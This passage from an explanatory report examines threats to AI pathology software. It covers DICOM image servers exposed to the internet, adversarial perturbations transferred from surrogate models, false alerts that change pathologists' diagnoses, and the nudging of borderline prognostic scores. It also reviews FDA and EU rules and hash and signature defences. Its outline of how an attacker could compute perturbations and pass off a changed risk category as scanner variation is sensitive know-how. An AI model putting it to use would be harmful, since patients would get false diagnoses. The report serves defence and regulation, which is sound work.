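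Innolitics reports that most American laboratories still make their primary diagnoses with glass slides and a microscope. This reduces their exposure, because an altered image file can't mislead a pathologist who diagnoses from the glass slide. It can still mislead software that later analyses the digitised slide.

### Image servers open to the internet

Hospitals exchange most medical images with DICOM, a standard for both the file format and how machines send files to each other. It dates from 1993 and leaves many protections optional. Yaben and colleagues explain that a server may ignore the part of a request that identifies the user, and that many products arrive with authentication switched off.

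An internet scan in January 2026 found 3,979 real DICOM services. This count excludes decoys and faulty responses, which made up 39% of the apparent total. All of the services accepted unencrypted connections from strangers, and 1,551 had known flaws that an outsider could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and warning the operators brought only modest, short-lived improvement.

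Other counts are similar. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by TrendAI, which sells protection for such systems, found 3,627 servers in late 2025. Five of them used the port reserved for encrypted traffic. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) found more than 30 servers in the United Kingdom.

Yaben and colleagues write that servers which accept connections from anyone typically allow every operation, including storing images. For ethical reasons, they tested only whether the servers answered, so it is unknown how many would accept a falsified image.

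Strangers look for these servers. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) reports that a decoy received 3,425 DICOM requests from 1,283 addresses in nine months. Most visitors who tested the connection to decoys run by Yaben and colleagues never asked for data. The researchers suspect that skilled intruders recognised the decoy and left, but many visitors may just have been cataloguing the internet.

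These studies provide little evidence about tissue slides, because DICOM servers mostly hold X-rays and other scans. Innolitics describes the DICOM version for slides as mature but only partly adopted, and most slide scanners save files in their manufacturers' own formats. These formats offer little protection, since software that reads the common ones is freely available. Several are based on TIFF, which has no built-in way to prove that a file is unchanged. DICOM supports digital signatures, but they are optional.

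### What outsiders can learn about the models

An attacker who can reach the images still needs a suitable perturbation, which is easier to compute because developers publish their architectures, share pretrained weights and use the same public slide collections. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked ResNet-50s that classified eye, chest and skin images, using perturbations computed on separately trained ResNet-50s. Accuracy fell to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9% respectively. This method worked less well on lymph node tiles, especially when the attacker had to train their own model on images from different patients.

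Private training slides give commercial products some protection. Paige Prostate's developers used 33,543 slide images for training, according to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*. A company that builds on a public feature extractor loses much of that protection.

Standardisation also helps the attacker. An attack on a self-driving car has to work in changing light and from many angles, whereas clinics take medical images under fixed conditions. Innolitics reports that all four products in its comparison are authorised for images from a single scanner model, so an attacker knows the resolution and file format in advance. All four are also locked, meaning the model doesn't change between approved versions. This makes a product easier to validate, but a perturbation that works on one copy should work on every copy of that version until the company replaces it.

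Replacement can be slow. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues note that most American hospitals in 2013 still used a diagnostic coding system published in 1978.

### Results that a pathologist can and cannot check

Pathologists can reject a false tumour alert, but they don't always do so. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, describes a reader study in which twelve pathologists read slides first unaided and then with the software's alerts. They correctly called a slide benign in 1,027 unaided readings, but changed 36 of these to a positive diagnosis after seeing the alerts.

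That is 3.5% of all the benign readings, but the software flagged only some of the slides, so a larger share of its false alerts must have changed a correct diagnosis. In a separate study, the software flagged 8.4% of benign slides. At that rate, the 1,027 readings would have included about 86 false alerts, and about two in five would have changed the diagnosis. This is a rough estimate, because the reader study included many difficult slides and pathologists can order extra stains in practice. Still, an attacker who caused false alerts could expect some of them to lead to false diagnoses.

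Predictions of biomarkers and prognosis are harder to verify than a diagnosis of cancer. Hospitals often buy biomarker software to avoid some of the standard tests that would expose an error, and no such test exists for a ten-year risk. The pathologist who approves an ArteraAI Prostate report can confirm that the slide contains cancer, but can't see whether this patient's cancer will spread. Doctors can compare the prediction with the stage, the Gleason score and blood tests, and according to the FDA summary, the result is unlikely to be the only factor in a decision. Somebody might question a prediction that contradicted all of those, but a moderate change to the predicted risk would be easy to accept, because the software is useful when it adds information that the other measures miss.

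In the FDA's main study, the estimated ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% for patients in the high category and 3.3% for those in the low one. Near a boundary between categories, ordinary variation between scans can change a sample's category. Three laboratories each scanned the same samples five times. For one sample, with a mean estimated risk of 4.5%, one laboratory got "low" all five times, while another got "intermediate" four times out of five. The standard deviation of that sample's estimated risk over all 15 scans was only about 0.1 percentage points.

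An attacker would need only a small shift in score to change the category of a patient near a boundary, and the shift would look like normal variation between scanners. Most patients are further from a boundary. At least 30 of the 52 samples stayed in the same category in every scan.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's rule for software that detects cancer on slides requires a diagram of the system's connections and their security protections. The manufacturer must also explain how it manages the risk of lost, corrupted or degraded images and keeps the software intact. The rule requires studies of the accuracy of highlighted regions, consistency between scanners and sites, and pathologists' performance with and without the software, but it does not mention adversarial testing. The separate rule for prognostic software has no special cybersecurity requirement, but US law on connected medical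 devices also applies. For ArteraAI Prostate, the manufacturer's security work included a list of the product's software components and threat modelling, a systematic analysis of how someone might attack the product.

The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate refers to the agency's September 2023 guidance on device cybersecurity, which the FDA has since revised. The guidance recommends threat modelling and security testing for the whole device. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists model evasion (the use of inputs crafted to make a model err) as a threat manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is advice, and a draft carries less weight than a final version.

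The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Cancer diagnostics that need a notified body's assessment count as high-risk. But the article doesn't specify how strong the attacks used in testing must be or what result counts as a pass, so a weak test might satisfy an assessor unless technical standards specify these.

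These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and diagnostics.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that early rules could commit hospitals to a mistaken view of the threat, and that withholding useful software until it could resist every attack might do more harm than good. As an intermediate step, they suggested recording a hash of each image at the moment of capture.

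### Hashes, signatures and access control

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and changing a single pixel value in a ten-billion-pixel scan changes about half of them. To check a scan, the software computes the hash again and compares it with the original hash. Unlike a detector trained on known noise patterns, this check works no matter how faint the perturbation is or how the attacker computed it.

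The original hash must be protected, because an attacker who can replace both the file and its hash can make the altered file pass the check. With a digital signature, the scanner signs the hash using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. An attacker would then need the secret key or control of the scanner. Access control reduces the number of people who can get either, by requiring each user and machine to prove its identity and by limiting what each may change.

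Legitimate changes to slide files complicate hash checks. Converting a slide from iSyntax to TIFF or compressing it produces a different file, so the old hash no longer matches. The software must check the original just before conversion, and the converter must sign the new version. If any step accepts unsigned files, an attacker can alter the slide at that step.

A digital signature cannot show whether someone tampered with the slide or lens before the scanner captured the image. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial pattern on the camera lens. In pathology, an attacker might instead choose a particular stain or place a fragment of foreign tissue on the slide, and the scanner would sign the image as usual.

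These measures also do not stop people who are entitled to submit images, and those people have most of the financial motives. A laboratory that wanted a higher risk category for the borderline prostate sample could scan the slide several times and submit the result it preferred, with a valid signature and without altering anything. To prevent this, the laboratory's systems would have to record every scan, and an auditor would have to ask why it had made more than one.
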